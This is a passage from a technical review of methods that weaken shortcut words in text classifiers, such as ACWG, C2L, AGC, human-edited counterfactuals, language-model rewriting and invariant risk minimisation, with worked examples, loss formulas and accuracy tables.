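4. ACWG treats the rewritten text as opposite in meaning and trains the classifier to separate it from the original.
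5. If only the shortcut word has changed, the correct label is still the same, so this training teaches the classifier that the shortcut word matters.

The search does not distinguish between word groups that change the classifier's prediction and those that change the correct label. The method could therefore strengthen the reliance on shortcut words that it is supposed to remove.

A shortcut word can be selected even if its effect is small. Suppose a classifier gives "This Spielberg film was wonderful" a positive probability of 0.97. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" lowers it to 0.15, for a score of 2.14. Masking "Spielberg" instead lowers it only to 0.85, for a score of 0.10. Making both changes lowers it to 0.08, for a score of 2.63, so the search selects the group that includes the name.

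Here the rewritten text really is negative, so the harm is smaller than in premise 5. But it doesn't include the name "Spielberg", so training on it doesn't weaken the link between that name and praise.

The danger may be greater in toxicity detection, where Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relies on words for racial, ethnic and religious groups. If a toxic comment contains both an insult and the name of a group, ACWG may replace both to create the harmless version. The classifier then sees the name only in the toxic version, which is the association between group names and toxicity that causes false alarms.

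These searches pick up irrelevant words. Martens and Provost applied theirs to pages that their classifier had wrongly passed as harmless. For one pornographic page, deleting "policy", "gear", "found" and "blog" changed the classifier's decision, though "gear" and "found" are almost no evidence of whether a page is pornographic. This result is useful to Martens and Provost because a developer can read the list and correct the classifier, whereas ACWG uses its groups for training without anyone reading them.

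It is unclear how often this happens in ACWG. Song and colleagues print the groups from four texts, and these are mostly opinion words, insults and swear words. One of the abusive comments also mentions Muslims, and the search did not select that word. These examples are reassuring, but four chosen texts can't show how common shortcut words are across all the groups. Song and colleagues also measure how often replacing a group reverses the prediction. This rate can't show how common shortcut words are either, since a classifier that relies on "Spielberg" may change its prediction when the name is replaced.

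### Checking a word with several substitutes

Before ACWG, Choi and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier methods and included a check in C2L to address it. C2L takes the word with the highest attribution score and uses a copy of BERT that has not been trained on the task to generate four substitutes. The task classifier then labels the four resulting sentences. If it labels two positive and two negative, C2L accepts the word as label-deciding. Otherwise, C2L tries the word with the next-highest score, and so on until a word passes.

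For "boring" in "the movie was boring", BERT might suggest "great", "funny", "bad" and "long", and the labels would probably be mixed. Substitutes for "the" would probably all get the same label. BERT never saw the training reviews, so a coincidence in them can't affect which words it suggests. Using four substitutes makes the result less sensitive to a single wrong prediction. Choi and colleagues found in early trials that using fewer led to mistakes.

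To get useful suggestions, the method gives BERT a blend of the original word and the mask token, because BERT is poor at finding substitutes when the word is completely hidden. For NLI, the method gives BERT only the sentence that contains the word. Otherwise, given the premise "a soccer game with multiple males playing", BERT would tend to fill the gap in "some men are [blank] a sport" with "playing", which is already in the premise.

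However, the labels still come from the classifier that may have learned the shortcut. In "This Spielberg film was wonderful", the check should work, since "wonderful" will probably keep the prediction positive whichever name BERT suggests. But in "This is a Spielberg film through and through", a classifier that has learned to link some directors with praise and others with criticism might label two names positive and two negative, and the check would then accept "Spielberg". The check is most reliable when the shortcut is weak or the rest of the sentence is clearly positive or negative.

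The test is also strict, because even if each of the four substitutes independently had an equal chance of either label, exactly two would be positive only 37.5% of the time. Many words that decide the label will fail, and after each failure a word further down the list could pass by accident.

Choi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which word to mask, with otherwise similar training. The figures are accuracies on texts that people had rewritten to change the label.

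| How the method chooses the word | Film reviews | NLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss gradient, no check | 91.9% | 53.2% |
| Loss gradient, checked with one altered text | 90.9% | 53.0% |
| Loss gradient, checked with a similar training text | 91.1% | 50.4% |
| Loss gradient, checked with four substitutes | 92.6% | 54.5% |

Four substitutes gave the highest accuracy, but the lead over the version with no check was smaller than the variation between training runs. Eight further tests on text from other sources give better evidence, because four substitutes beat one altered text in all of them, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The check is fairly slow, adding about five hours to training on SST-2.

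*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) applies the same idea more directly, by prompting a large language model to replace the masked words in a review so that the review becomes positive. BERT's four suggestions may all be synonyms of the original word, whereas this prompt is specifically for words that would change the label. If no natural wording changes the label, the masked words probably don't decide it.

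### Checking a word against opposite labels

AGC, the earlier method of Wang and Culotta that generates counterfactuals automatically, doesn't rely on the classifier's predictions for its check. It starts with about 200 words that have large weights in a simple classifier. For each one, it looks for two nearly identical texts with opposite labels, where one contains the word and the other has a different high-weight word instead. Among the pairs it found are:

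| Text | Text with the opposite label | Similarity without the underlying word |
|---|---|---|
| "This was an amazing book." | "This was a boring book" | 0.977 |
| "This short story was a disappointment." | "This was a great short story." | 0.992 |
| "Fantastic film." | "Terrible film." | 1.00 |

AGC removes the high-weight word from each text, measures similarity with a pretrained BERT, and accepts the word if its best pair scores above 0.95. The labels come from the reviewers' ratings, so a classifier's reliance on "Spielberg" can't produce a match by itself.

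Two students had separately marked which words they considered label-deciding. They agreed with 27 of the 32 words AGC accepted on film reviews and 19 of the 23 it accepted on Kindle reviews. Most of AGC's choices were sound, but it found only a quarter of the 76 high-weight words the students had marked in the Kindle data. Many label-deciding words never appear in a pair of sentences that are similar enough.

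Shortcut words can also pass the check, because each sentence has the label of its whole review. If a favourable review contained "It's a Spielberg film" and an unfavourable one contained "It's a Seagal film", the names would pass even though neither sentence expresses an opinion.

Choi and colleagues tried a check based on matching, but it did worse than their four substitutes on both tests in the earlier table. It did particularly badly with small training sets, which contain fewer close matches.

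### Does using several groups help?

ACWG has neither of these checks. It guards against a badly chosen group by using three groups for each text and learning during training how much weight to give each one. Song and colleagues found that two or three groups worked best on most datasets, and that accuracy fell when they used only the top-scoring group. They suggest that a single group leaves too little room for error, while a fourth tends to add noise because its effect on the prediction is smaller.

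This gives weaker protection than it would if the groups' errors were independent. The errors are related because all the groups come from one search on one classifier and often share most of their words. Song and colleagues regard the overlap as an advantage because it reinforces the words that the groups have in common. The overlap does help when the shared word is "beautiful", but it reinforces the shortcut when the shared word is "Spielberg", and no choice of weights can help if every group contains the name.

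C2L's check would not be easy to add to ACWG because it replaces one word at a time. In a review with both "wonderful" and "masterpiece", it could reject both words, because when either is replaced, the other keeps the prediction positive. A check for groups would have to replace all the words together and get the new labels from a source other than the classifier, to avoid its bias. Matching would also be difficult, because two texts that differ in three opinion words but are otherwise nearly identical will be even rarer than the single-word pairs that are already hard to find with AGC.

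## Turning a word group into a counterfactual example

Once ACWG has chosen a group of words, it has to replace them so that the text has the opposite label. If the replacement fails, the classifier trains on a text whose correct label is unchanged or unclear, however good the search was. People do this editing well, so researchers usually compare the output of automatic methods with human-edited texts.

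### Editing by hand

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They gave each of 2,500 IMDB film reviews, half of them positive, to two workers. They asked the workers to revise the review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one for each original. This left 1,707 original reviews for training and 488 for testing, each with a revised version.

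For NLI, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis, once for each of the two other labels. Three different workers then checked the label of each new pair, and about 9% of the data failed this check. Revising a review took roughly five minutes in pilot studies, and payments to workers came to $10,778.

The workers reversed reviews in many ways besides replacing adjectives with their opposites. One changed a setting that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Others put sarcastic quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" in a description of a film's view, or changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Two workers given the same review also tended to edit different words. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed, with 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. There are evidently many ways to reverse a long review,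 so ACWG's search has no single correct group to find.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on the original reviews, the revised ones, or both. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and of a support-vector machine, which here is a simple classifier that gives each word a weight.

| Training reviews | Simple classifier, original tests | Simple classifier, revised tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, revised tests |
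|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both together | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The simple classifier did no better than guessing on the revisions when trained on the originals, and it did almost as badly on the originals when trained on the revisions. This is because words like "horror" and "romantic" are linked to opposite labels in the two sets. In the originals, "horror" is more common in negative reviews, and workers had no reason to remove it when they made those reviews positive. In the combined set, it appears about equally often under both labels, so it no longer helps predict the label.

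The last row shows that more text alone doesn't explain the improvement. Doubling the number of originals raised the simple classifier's accuracy on revised reviews by about 3 points, while adding the revisions raised it by 36.

BERT had much less to gain, because its accuracy was initially only 5 points lower on the revisions than on the original reviews. This fits with UNMASK, which did not find shortcuts in BERT's sentiment predictions. Some of BERT's improvement may also come from learning the workers' writing style, since a separate BERT classifier could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time.

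Another experiment suggests how much of the original reviews' predictive power comes from words that don't decide the label. The researchers deleted every edited passage from the training reviews, leaving text compatible with either label. Three of the older kinds of classifier still scored 58 to 60% on intact reviews, while BERT scored 49.2%.

### Swapping words for their antonyms

AGC is an attempt to get the same benefit without paying editors. Its matching check produces a list of label-deciding words, and AGC looks up their antonyms in an online dictionary. It keeps an antonym only if a simple classifier gives it a weight of the opposite sign to the original word's. If no antonym qualifies, it tries the antonyms of the word's synonyms. For example, it finds "lively" and "colorful" as replacements for "dull". AGC then replaces every listed word in a text and gives the new text the opposite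 label.

Replacing "boring" with "interesting" turns "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive example. The word "free" now appears under both labels in the training data. In Wang and Culotta's experiment, this changed the weight of "free" from −1.41 to −0.92, so the shortcut became weaker but did not disappear. The weight of "awesome" rose from 0.58 to 1.84.

They tested classifiers on original texts and on texts that people had edited to reverse the label. Each cell below shows the accuracy on the original texts, then on the edited texts.

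| Added training examples | Full film reviews | Sentences from film reviews | Sentences from Kindle reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% / 61.5% | 71.1% / 60.5% | 88.8% / 51.4% |
| Antonym swaps, automatic word list | 74.2% / 74.4% | 68.5% / 66.0% | 86.6% / 62.4% |
| Antonym swaps, human word list | 77.3% / 85.7% | 68.5% / 72.6% | 75.2% / 72.0% |
| Human-edited texts | 81.8% / 86.9% | 70.5% / 76.2% | Not available |

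The first row shows the drops of 10 to 37 points mentioned earlier. Wang and Culotta summarize the improvement on edited texts as 12 to 25 points, but the fully automatic method gained only 12.9, 5.5 and 11.0 points. The 12 to 25 point range matches the classifiers that had human help with either the word list or the editing.

That help can take little work. The human word lists in the table had 264 to 285 words each, and on full film reviews the list did almost as well as 1,707 human-edited reviews. Wang and Culotta say in their introduction that about 50 words match the edited reviews, but their later analysis and conclusion put the number at about 100. Further words add little because they are rare and tend to occur alongside words already on the list. Marking even 100 words is far less work than rewriting 1,700 reviews. On single sentences, however, the complete list was still 3.6 points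 behind human editing.

Antonym swaps also made the classifiers less accurate on ordinary reviews. Using the human word list lowered accuracy on original Kindle sentences by 13.6 points. When Wang and Culotta repeated the experiment with an LSTM, the automatic list raised accuracy on edited film reviews by 3.7 points but lowered it on the originals by 12.0.

They attribute losses of this kind to weakening the shortcuts, which are still useful evidence in the original test set. But adding human-edited texts, which weaken the same shortcuts, did not reduce accuracy on full original reviews. Most of the loss probably comes from poor counterfactuals, such as texts that still express the old opinion but carry the new label.

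### What ACWG's replacements produce

ACWG uses antonyms too, with the mask token as a fallback, but it replaces only the words in the selected group.

Replacing the words in a group with their antonyms can work well. In the film review where the top group was "beautiful" and "loves", the obvious antonyms give a review of a film that "hates" its characters and says something rather "ugly" about human nature. Any reader would call that review negative.

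In another of Song and colleagues' examples, a reviewer complains that a coffee has no flavour, no taste and no aroma, and adds "poor choice do not try". The top group was "no", "purchase" and "recommend". Whatever words replace these, "poor choice do not try" remains, so the review is still negative.

Replacing too few words is harmful even when the result isn't plainly wrong. Readers might call the half-edited "A boring and important film" negative, mixed or mildly positive. If a method like AGC labels it negative and adds it to the training set alongside the original, "important" appears once in a positive text and once in a negative one, so the pair gives the classifier no reason to treat the word as praise.

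The same thing happens to every word that an edit leaves in place. This is the purpose of the edit when the word is "Spielberg", but it also happens to any label-deciding word that the edit misses. That is a better argument for changing words in groups than the awkwardness of the half-edited sentence.

Masking a word has a different problem, because it removes evidence for one label without adding any for the other. "This film was wonderful" becomes "This film was [blank]", which could be praise or a complaint. A classifier will still output a probability, but it has to base it on the remaining text, which may include shortcut words.

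In toxicity detection, masks are probably common, since few insults have an antonym. They also work better there, but only for turning toxic comments into non-toxic ones. A comment is non-toxic if it contains nothing toxic, so masking its insults may well make it harmless. But masking words in "Thanks for the lift home", or replacing them with antonyms, will not make it abusive. Half the comments in one of Song and colleagues' toxicity datasets are non-toxic, and ACWG treats its altered versions of these as opposites too, although most of them must be as harmless as the originals.

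ACWG's training limits the damage somewhat because, unlike AGC, it doesn't give the altered text a label. It only trains the classifier to represent that text differently from the original. This is reasonable for "This film was wonderful" and "This film was [blank]", but not for two versions of the same harmless comment.

### The label flipping rate

To measure how well the replacements work, Song and colleagues use the label flipping rate. They run the altered texts through a classifier and count how many still get the original text's correct label:

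label flipping rate = 1 − (altered texts that still get the original's correct label) / (all altered texts)

The label flipping rate is the share of altered texts that the classifier no longer gives their original label. If 700 of 1,000 altered texts keep their label, the rate is 30%. The earlier figure for single words in long Amazon reviews, under 10%, is a label flipping rate. The rate was higher when ACWG replaced the top-scoring group, and higher still when it could use any of three groups.

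The main weakness of this measure is that it relies on a classifier's predictions. An altered text counts as a success if the classifier labels it negative, even if a reader would still call it positive. The comparison between single words and groups is also partly circular. ACWG picks groups because they greatly change a classifier's output, so it isn't surprising that they change its predicted label more often than single words do.

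The label flipping rate also counts the classifier's existing mistakes, because it compares the new prediction with the correct label and not with the earlier prediction. If a classifier misclassifies 5% of the texts before any edits, its label flipping rate is already 5%. Some of the flips for single words may therefore be errors the classifier made before the edit.

The counting method also favors the figure for three groups. A text counts as flipped if at least one of its three altered versions flips. Since the top-scoring group is one of the three, the combined rate can't be lower than the rate for that group alone. If each group flipped 20% of the texts, for instance, the combined rate could be anywhere between 20% and 60%, even though no single edit worked better than before.

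In practice the increase was small. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that using more groups is not always better, but one would also expect a small increase from groups that share most of their words. They do not report asking people to label a sample of the altered texts without seeing the originals, which would have been more informative.

### Rewriting with language models

Swapping in antonyms can't produce the sarcasm, qualifications and added phrases that human editors used, but a language model can. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) steered a language model towards the opposite sentiment and allowed it to make larger edits, as long as the result still resembled the original. In some settings, training on these looser rewrites produced better sentiment classifiers than training on human-edited texts.

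Newer methods use general-purpose models that can follow instructions. iFlip, which Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, introduced in January 2026, gives the model several attempts at each text:

1. A language model rewrites the text to fit a target label.
2. A trained classifier, such as BERT, labels the rewrite. If it predicts the target label, the process stops.
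3. Otherwise the language model tries again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or a written critique. It gets up to five further attempts.

Rewriting film reviews with a language model of 7 billion parameters changed BERT's prediction for 96 to 99% of them, depending on the feedback. For NLI pairs in which the language model could rewrite only the premise, the prediction changed in 56 to 66% of cases. Stopping at the first success was important because later rewrites often undid it.

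Careful word selection probably matters less when a language model does the rewriting than it does in ACWG, which can change only the words it has selected. When the feedback listed the words ranked highest by SHAP, an attribution method, the success rate was 96.8% on film reviews and 80.2% on news topics. With randomly chosen words, it was 97.0% and 79.4%. For rewritten premises, random words did better than any of the four attribution methods. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model often ignored the list and rephrased whole sentences. Still, pointing to the most important words led to slightly more flips and smaller edits than pointing to the least important ones.

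iFlip also has the same weakness as the label flipping rate, because a classifier decides when a rewrite has succeeded. One way to see how much this matters is to give the rewrites to another classifier. If an edit has really reversed the meaning, RoBERTa should usually notice it as well as BERT. With the classifier's confidence as feedback, the share of news articles whose predicted label changed was 78.4% for BERT but only 55.2% for RoBERTa. For film reviews it fell from 96.4% to 89.5%. The news rewrites of a 70-billion-parameter model held up better, going from 89.0% to 80.4%. So the smaller model was often finding weaknesses particular to BERT, especially on news, where it had to change an article's topic.

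Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the smaller model's rewrites. The iFlip row below shows the results with feedback from LIME, which gave the best result on human-edited reviews.

| Added training examples | Original film reviews | Human-edited film reviews | NLI pairs with human-edited premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 50.1% | 33.4% |
| iFlip rewrites | 91.4% | 90.9% | 28.9% |
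| Human edits | 92.7% | 91.3% | 50.9% |

On film reviews, the automatic rewrites were almost as good as human editing. This is far better than AGC's result, but the baseline classifier was unusually weak. It did no better than chance on edited reviews, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 82.2% on their own edited reviews without training on any counterfactuals. Part of the improvement may therefore come from having more training text of any kind.

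Adding the rewrites left the NLI classifier scoring worse than guessing among three labels, which would score about 33%. Human edits to the same kind of text did help, so the problem seems to be the rewrites. An NLI label depends on how two texts relate, and that relation is harder to reverse on purpose than an opinion.

*MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) trains the language model to write better counterfactuals. The model edits a text to change its own prediction. The researchers collect several edits of each text and score them by whether the prediction changes, how decisively it changes, and how small the edit is. They then train the model to prefer the highest-scoring edit to the lowest-scoring one. When they left out the score for small edits, the model changed its predictions more often, but it did so by rewriting far too much of the text.

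MACRO's edits improved classification slightly. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model to identify the topics of texts in seven languages, with and without the extra examples. MACRO's edits raised average accuracy from 92.5% to 93.1% on one dataset and from 76.9% to 77.2% on another, a set of Bible verses. Edits from the same model without the special training lowered accuracy to 91.8% and 75.2%.

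A likely reason for the decline is that some of the added labels were wrong. The researchers distinguish counterfactuals that change the correct label from their own, which aim to change a model's prediction. Yet for this experiment they labelled each edited text with the model's new prediction. An edit that changed the prediction but not the topic would have been added with the wrong label.

### Checking more than the label

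Aspect-based sentiment analysis places stricter requirements on edits, because the label applies to one feature of a product and not to the whole review. In "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull", a counterfactual for the battery has to criticise the battery and leave the opinion of the screen unchanged. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, give an example of a failed word swap that turns "The trackpad is nice and smooth" into "The trackpad is poor and smooth", which has the same fault as "A boring and important film".

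Their method, published in July 2026, first finds the phrase that expresses the opinion, using its distance from the feature's name and the grammar of the sentence. A language model rewrites only that phrase, so that a battery which "lasts all day" now "drains quickly", and another step repairs the grammar. The new sentence then has to pass six checks:

- The sentiment towards the chosen feature has changed.
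- The sentiment towards every other feature is the same.
- The overall meaning is still close to the original.
- The edit is small.
- The sentence is fluent.
- It doesn't contradict itself.

The method discards any sentence that fails a check. An outside evaluator found contradictions in 4.6% of the remaining sentences, compared with 46.7% of sentences made by swapping in words from a list of opposites. The rate was 14.6% for sentences that a language model produced from a prompt without the full set of checks.

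The next table shows how classifiers performed after training on each kind of example. To do well on the counterfactual pairs, a classifier has to change its prediction for the edited feature and keep its predictions for the others.

| Added training examples | Accuracy on ordinary tests | Accuracy on counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 62.8% |
| Word-list swaps | 86.8% | 64.1% |
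| Rewrites from a prompt | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| Checked rewrites | 88.4% | 74.6% |

Word-list swaps improved accuracy on the test pairs by 1.3 points, and checked rewrites improved it by 11.8. The comparison probably favours the checked rewrites somewhat, because the test pairs appear to have been made the same way, and classifiers tend to do better on text like their training data. That advantage can't explain the results on ordinary tests, where the swaps slightly reduced accuracy and the checked rewrites raised it by 1.2 points.

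Of the methods in the table, the word-list swaps are the closest to ACWG's edits, but Rafiuddin and colleagues' figures don't apply directly to ACWG. It can replace "nice" and "smooth" together, which would avoid the contradiction about the trackpad. Its task is also easier, since it only has to reverse the overall opinion of a review. But it leaves masks in its texts and has no check for fluency or contradiction. Adding such checks would be fairly simple, but the first two on the list depend on a sentiment classifier, and one that had learned a shortcut could let a bad edit through.

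## Training on counterfactuals, and the rival methods

A classifier can train on counterfactual examples in two ways. AGC adds them to the training texts with the opposite label, while C2L and ACWG leave them unlabeled and train the classifier to represent each one differently from its original. Other methods are designed to weaken shortcuts without creating new texts.

### Why an added copy weakens a shortcut

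Suppose "free" occurs in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. An editor copies each review and reverses the copy's label by changing words other than "free". This adds 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones. "Free" now occurs in 100 reviews of each kind, so by itself it no longer helps predict the label.

| Training reviews | Negative, with "free" | Positive, with "free" | Share negative |
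|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Twice as many originals | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Originals and flipped copies of half | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Originals and flipped copies of all | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Doubling the number of originals leaves the share where it was, as Gardner and colleagues' model of biased collection predicts. The flipped copies help because their imbalance runs the other way. If p is the original share and c is the fraction of reviews that get a flipped copy, the new share p′ satisfies

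p′ − ½ = (p − ½) · (1 − c) / (1 + c)

Adding counterfactual copies of half the reviews therefore removes two thirds of the imbalance, and removing all of it requires a copy of every review. An automatic method will rarely produce all these copies, because some reviews contain no word it can replace.

The counts for "free" can be balanced even if the edits are bad. Suppose all 80 negative reviews call the book "boring", and the editor misses that word in 20 of them but still labels the copies positive. "Free" is still balanced at 100 and 100. But "boring", which used to occur only in negative reviews, now also occurs in 20 positive ones, so the classifier learns to give it less weight. A different mistake is to replace "free" itself, which removes the word from the copy. If every edit did this, the counts would stay at 80 and 20.

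### Contrast instead of a label

C2L masks the word it has selected, so its counterfactuals have no clear label. Choi and colleagues therefore use contrastive training, which works on the classifier's internal representations of texts. For each original they make two altered versions:

- **Original (x):** "the movie was boring"
- **Meaning-preserving copy (x⁺), with some other word masked:** "[blank] movie was boring"
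- **Counterfactual (x⁻), with the label-deciding word masked:** "the movie was [blank]"

With one copy of each kind, the contrastive loss is

L_c = max(0, 1 + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻))

where d is the distance between two texts' representations in BERT. Training lowers the loss by drawing the meaning-preserving copy towards the original and pushing the counterfactual away. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.5, the loss is 0.7. It reaches zero once the counterfactual is farther away than the other copy by at least 1, a threshold called the margin, and the three texts then stop affecting this part of the training.

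The original and the counterfactual share every word except "boring", so the classifier can separate them only by using that word. If the review also contains "free", that word appears in both versions and doesn't help tell them apart. The meaning-preserving copy, by contrast, teaches the classifier that the masked word shouldn't matter much.

None of this tells the classifier which texts are positive. The ordinary loss still has to do that, so C2L minimises

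L = L_task + λ · L_c

where λ sets the weight of the contrastive part. Choi and colleagues used 0.1 for SST-2, 0.7 for IMDB and 1.0 for a set of Amazon food reviews, because a larger weight helped when the method found fewer label-deciding words. For NLI they switched the contrastive term off for neutral pairs. A neutral pair already lacks evidence for either of the other labels, much like a text with its deciding word masked.

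They also ran contrastive training without counterfactuals, using texts with the same label as close pairs and texts with different labels as distant pairs. On film reviews rewritten by people, this raised BERT's accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4%, while C2L reached 92.6%. On the rewritten NLI pairs, it lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 52.2%, while C2L raised it to 54.5%. C2L's results varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, but the pattern suggests that the choice of pairs matters more than the contrastive loss itself.

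### Several counterfactuals for each text

ACWG makes three counterfactuals, one for each word group, and a single meaning-preserving copy. To make the copy, Song and colleagues mask each word outside the groups with a probability of 50%. If the search has not put "Spielberg" in a group, the copy will often be "This [blank] film was wonderful", and pulling it towards the original teaches the classifier that the name is unimportant. If the search has put "Spielberg" in a group, the copy always keeps the name, and training pushes the counterfactual without it away from the original. Training can therefore weaken or strengthen a shortcut, depending on which words the search puts in the groups.

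A small network first compresses each text's representation into a shorter vector z. ACWG then computes one weight for each counterfactual:

α = softmax([z₁⁻, z₂⁻, z₃⁻] · W + b)

The brackets join the three vectors into one, and W and b are parameters that the model learns during training. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. Song and colleagues print the contrastive loss as

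L_CL = max(0, 1 + cos(z, z⁺) − Σ α_k · cos(z, z_k⁻))

(The printed version omits the sum sign, but the loss has to be a single number.) The term cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula has the same form as C2L's, but it uses a similarity where C2L uses a distance, which reverses its effect. The next table compares it with a corrected version that uses the distance 1 − cos.

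| Similarity to the original | Loss as printed | Loss with a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving copy 0.9, counterfactuals 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Meaning-preserving copy 0.1, counterfactuals 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The first row is the outcome Song and colleagues want, but the printed formula gives it a higher loss. A program that followed the formula literally would train the classifier to treat a review and its opposite alike. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the write-up, though it's impossible to tell from the published results which version the code used.

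The full loss is again the ordinary loss plus λ times the contrastive one. Song and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and got the best averages with the two smaller ones. Even a weight of 0.01 is not negligible, because a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 has an ordinary loss of only about 0.01, and a contrastive loss of 1 adds the same amount after weighting.

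### Does the vote pick the best edit?

Song and colleagues call the learned weights a voting mechanism and expect it to reduce the damage from a badly chosen group. The formula suggests otherwise. This is an inference from the mathematics, and it assumes that the loss uses a distance:

L_CL = max(0, 1 + d⁺ − (α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃))

Training adjusts the weights, like every other parameter, to lower the loss. Because the weights must add up to one, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the largest distance. Suppose the meaning-preserving copy is at distance 0.1 and the counterfactuals are at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. The loss is 0.5 with equal weights, and moving all the weight to the third counterfactual lowers it to zero without changing any text's representation.

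The weights also control how strongly training pushes each counterfactual away from the original. The farthest counterfactual gets the strongest push, and the one the classifier still confuses with the original gets the weakest, even though the classifier has the most to learn from it. A large distance means the classifier reacts strongly to the edit, which might be because the edit reversed the review's meaning or because it removed a shortcut word. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases, so the vote could favour a group containing "Spielberg" for the same reason the search selected it.

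How far this goes in practice is uncertain. All texts share the same W and b, so training can't optimize the weights for each text separately, and it lasts only five passes through the data. Song and colleagues don't report the learned weights. If they were nearly equal, the mechanism would amount to a plain average.

The ablation study compares ACWG with two reduced versions. One drops the voting and uses only the top-scoring group. The other also drops the word groups and replaces only the single most influential word. Both were less accurate on average than the full method for every source domain, and dropping the word groups reduced accuracy more. This supports the method's main idea, that words should change together. The evidence for voting is weaker, because removing it also cut the number of counterfactuals per text from three to one. A version with three equally weighted counterfactuals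 would have isolated the effect of the learned weights.

Two or three groups worked best on most datasets, so Song and colleagues used three throughout. They chose this number and λ by comparing accuracy in the target domains, which a developer without labelled texts from the target domain couldn't do.

### Hiding the keywords

MASKER, the method whose attention-based word scores came up earlier, treats influential words as a danger. Moon and colleagues designed it for cases such as a topic classifier that assigns any text containing "apple" to the company Apple, including "I ate an apple this morning". It adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

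L = L_CE + λ₁ · L_reconstruct + λ₂ · L_entropy

For the reconstruction term, MASKER masks some of the keywords and trains the model to recover them from the rest of the text, so that the model has to use context. For the entropy term, it masks much of the context and trains the classifier to give every label the same probability, so that it won't make confident predictions from keywords alone. Adding the keyword-masked texts to the training data with their original labels worked less well than reconstruction.

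MASKER's entropy term suits topic classification better than sentiment classification. If the keywords in "This Spielberg film was wonderful" are "Spielberg" and "wonderful", MASKER trains the classifier to give both labels equal probability when it sees little besides those words. This discourages the classifier from relying on "Spielberg", as it should, but also from relying on "wonderful", which is good evidence even out of context.

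Moon and colleagues report that MASKER cut the drop in BERT's accuracy between food reviews and IMDB film reviews from 19.2 to 10.9 points. When Choi and colleagues ran the published code on the same pair of domains, MASKER scored 78.3%, below plain BERT's 82.8%. It also scored below BERT in six of their seven other cross-domain tests. They attribute the disagreement to different dataset settings, but whatever the cause, a developer can't rely on the improvement.

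### Looking for links that stay the same

Invariant risk minimisation uses a different clue. A shortcut's strength often varies from one source of data to another, while the meaning of "wonderful" is much the same everywhere. The method therefore needs training texts from at least two sources, called environments, and it penalises a classifier that isn't equally well suited to all of them:

total loss = Σ_e [ R_e + λ · (∂R_e/∂w at w = 1)² ]

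R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies all the classifier's scores. The derivative shows whether more or less confidence would lower the loss in that environment. If the derivative is zero in every environment, there is no penalty.

For example, suppose an actor's name agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The pooled rate is 80%, so ordinary training on the name alone would give 80% confidence, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The score behind a probability of 0.8 is ln 4, about 1.39, so the derivatives are 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.139 and 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.139. A classifier that ignores the name has a score of zero, so its penalty is zero. The squared derivatives are only about 0.019 each, while using the name lowers the ordinary loss by about 0.05 in the first environment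 and 0.33 in the second, an average of 0.19. λ therefore has to be at least about 10 before ignoring the name becomes the better option.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested this on the three kinds of misleading link described earlier, using three datasets for each. When they reversed the link in the test data, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The largest gain, from 14.7% to 72.8%, came on film descriptions with inserted words that had agreed with the label. On data where the link still held, the method scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training, because it had discarded evidence that still worked there.

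A biography dataset with a natural link between gender and profession gave similar results. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy with the link reversed rose from 43.4% to 78.8%, although Grunenwald and colleagues had resampled the data so that the link was stronger in one environment than in the other. The actors' names were harder:

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | Invariance, λ = 100 |
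|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name points to the wrong label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but also worse at classifying reviews without them. With λ = 10, overall accuracy rose from 73.9% to 74.5%, but most of the sensitivity remained.

The developer doesn't have to know what the shortcut is, but must divide the data into environments where its strength differs, which can be difficult. If the environments are identical, the method reduces to ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work that found little benefit from using the natural genres in MNLI as environments. A fully fine-tuned model, unlike theirs, also has more ways to satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut.

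### Giving more weight to the exceptions

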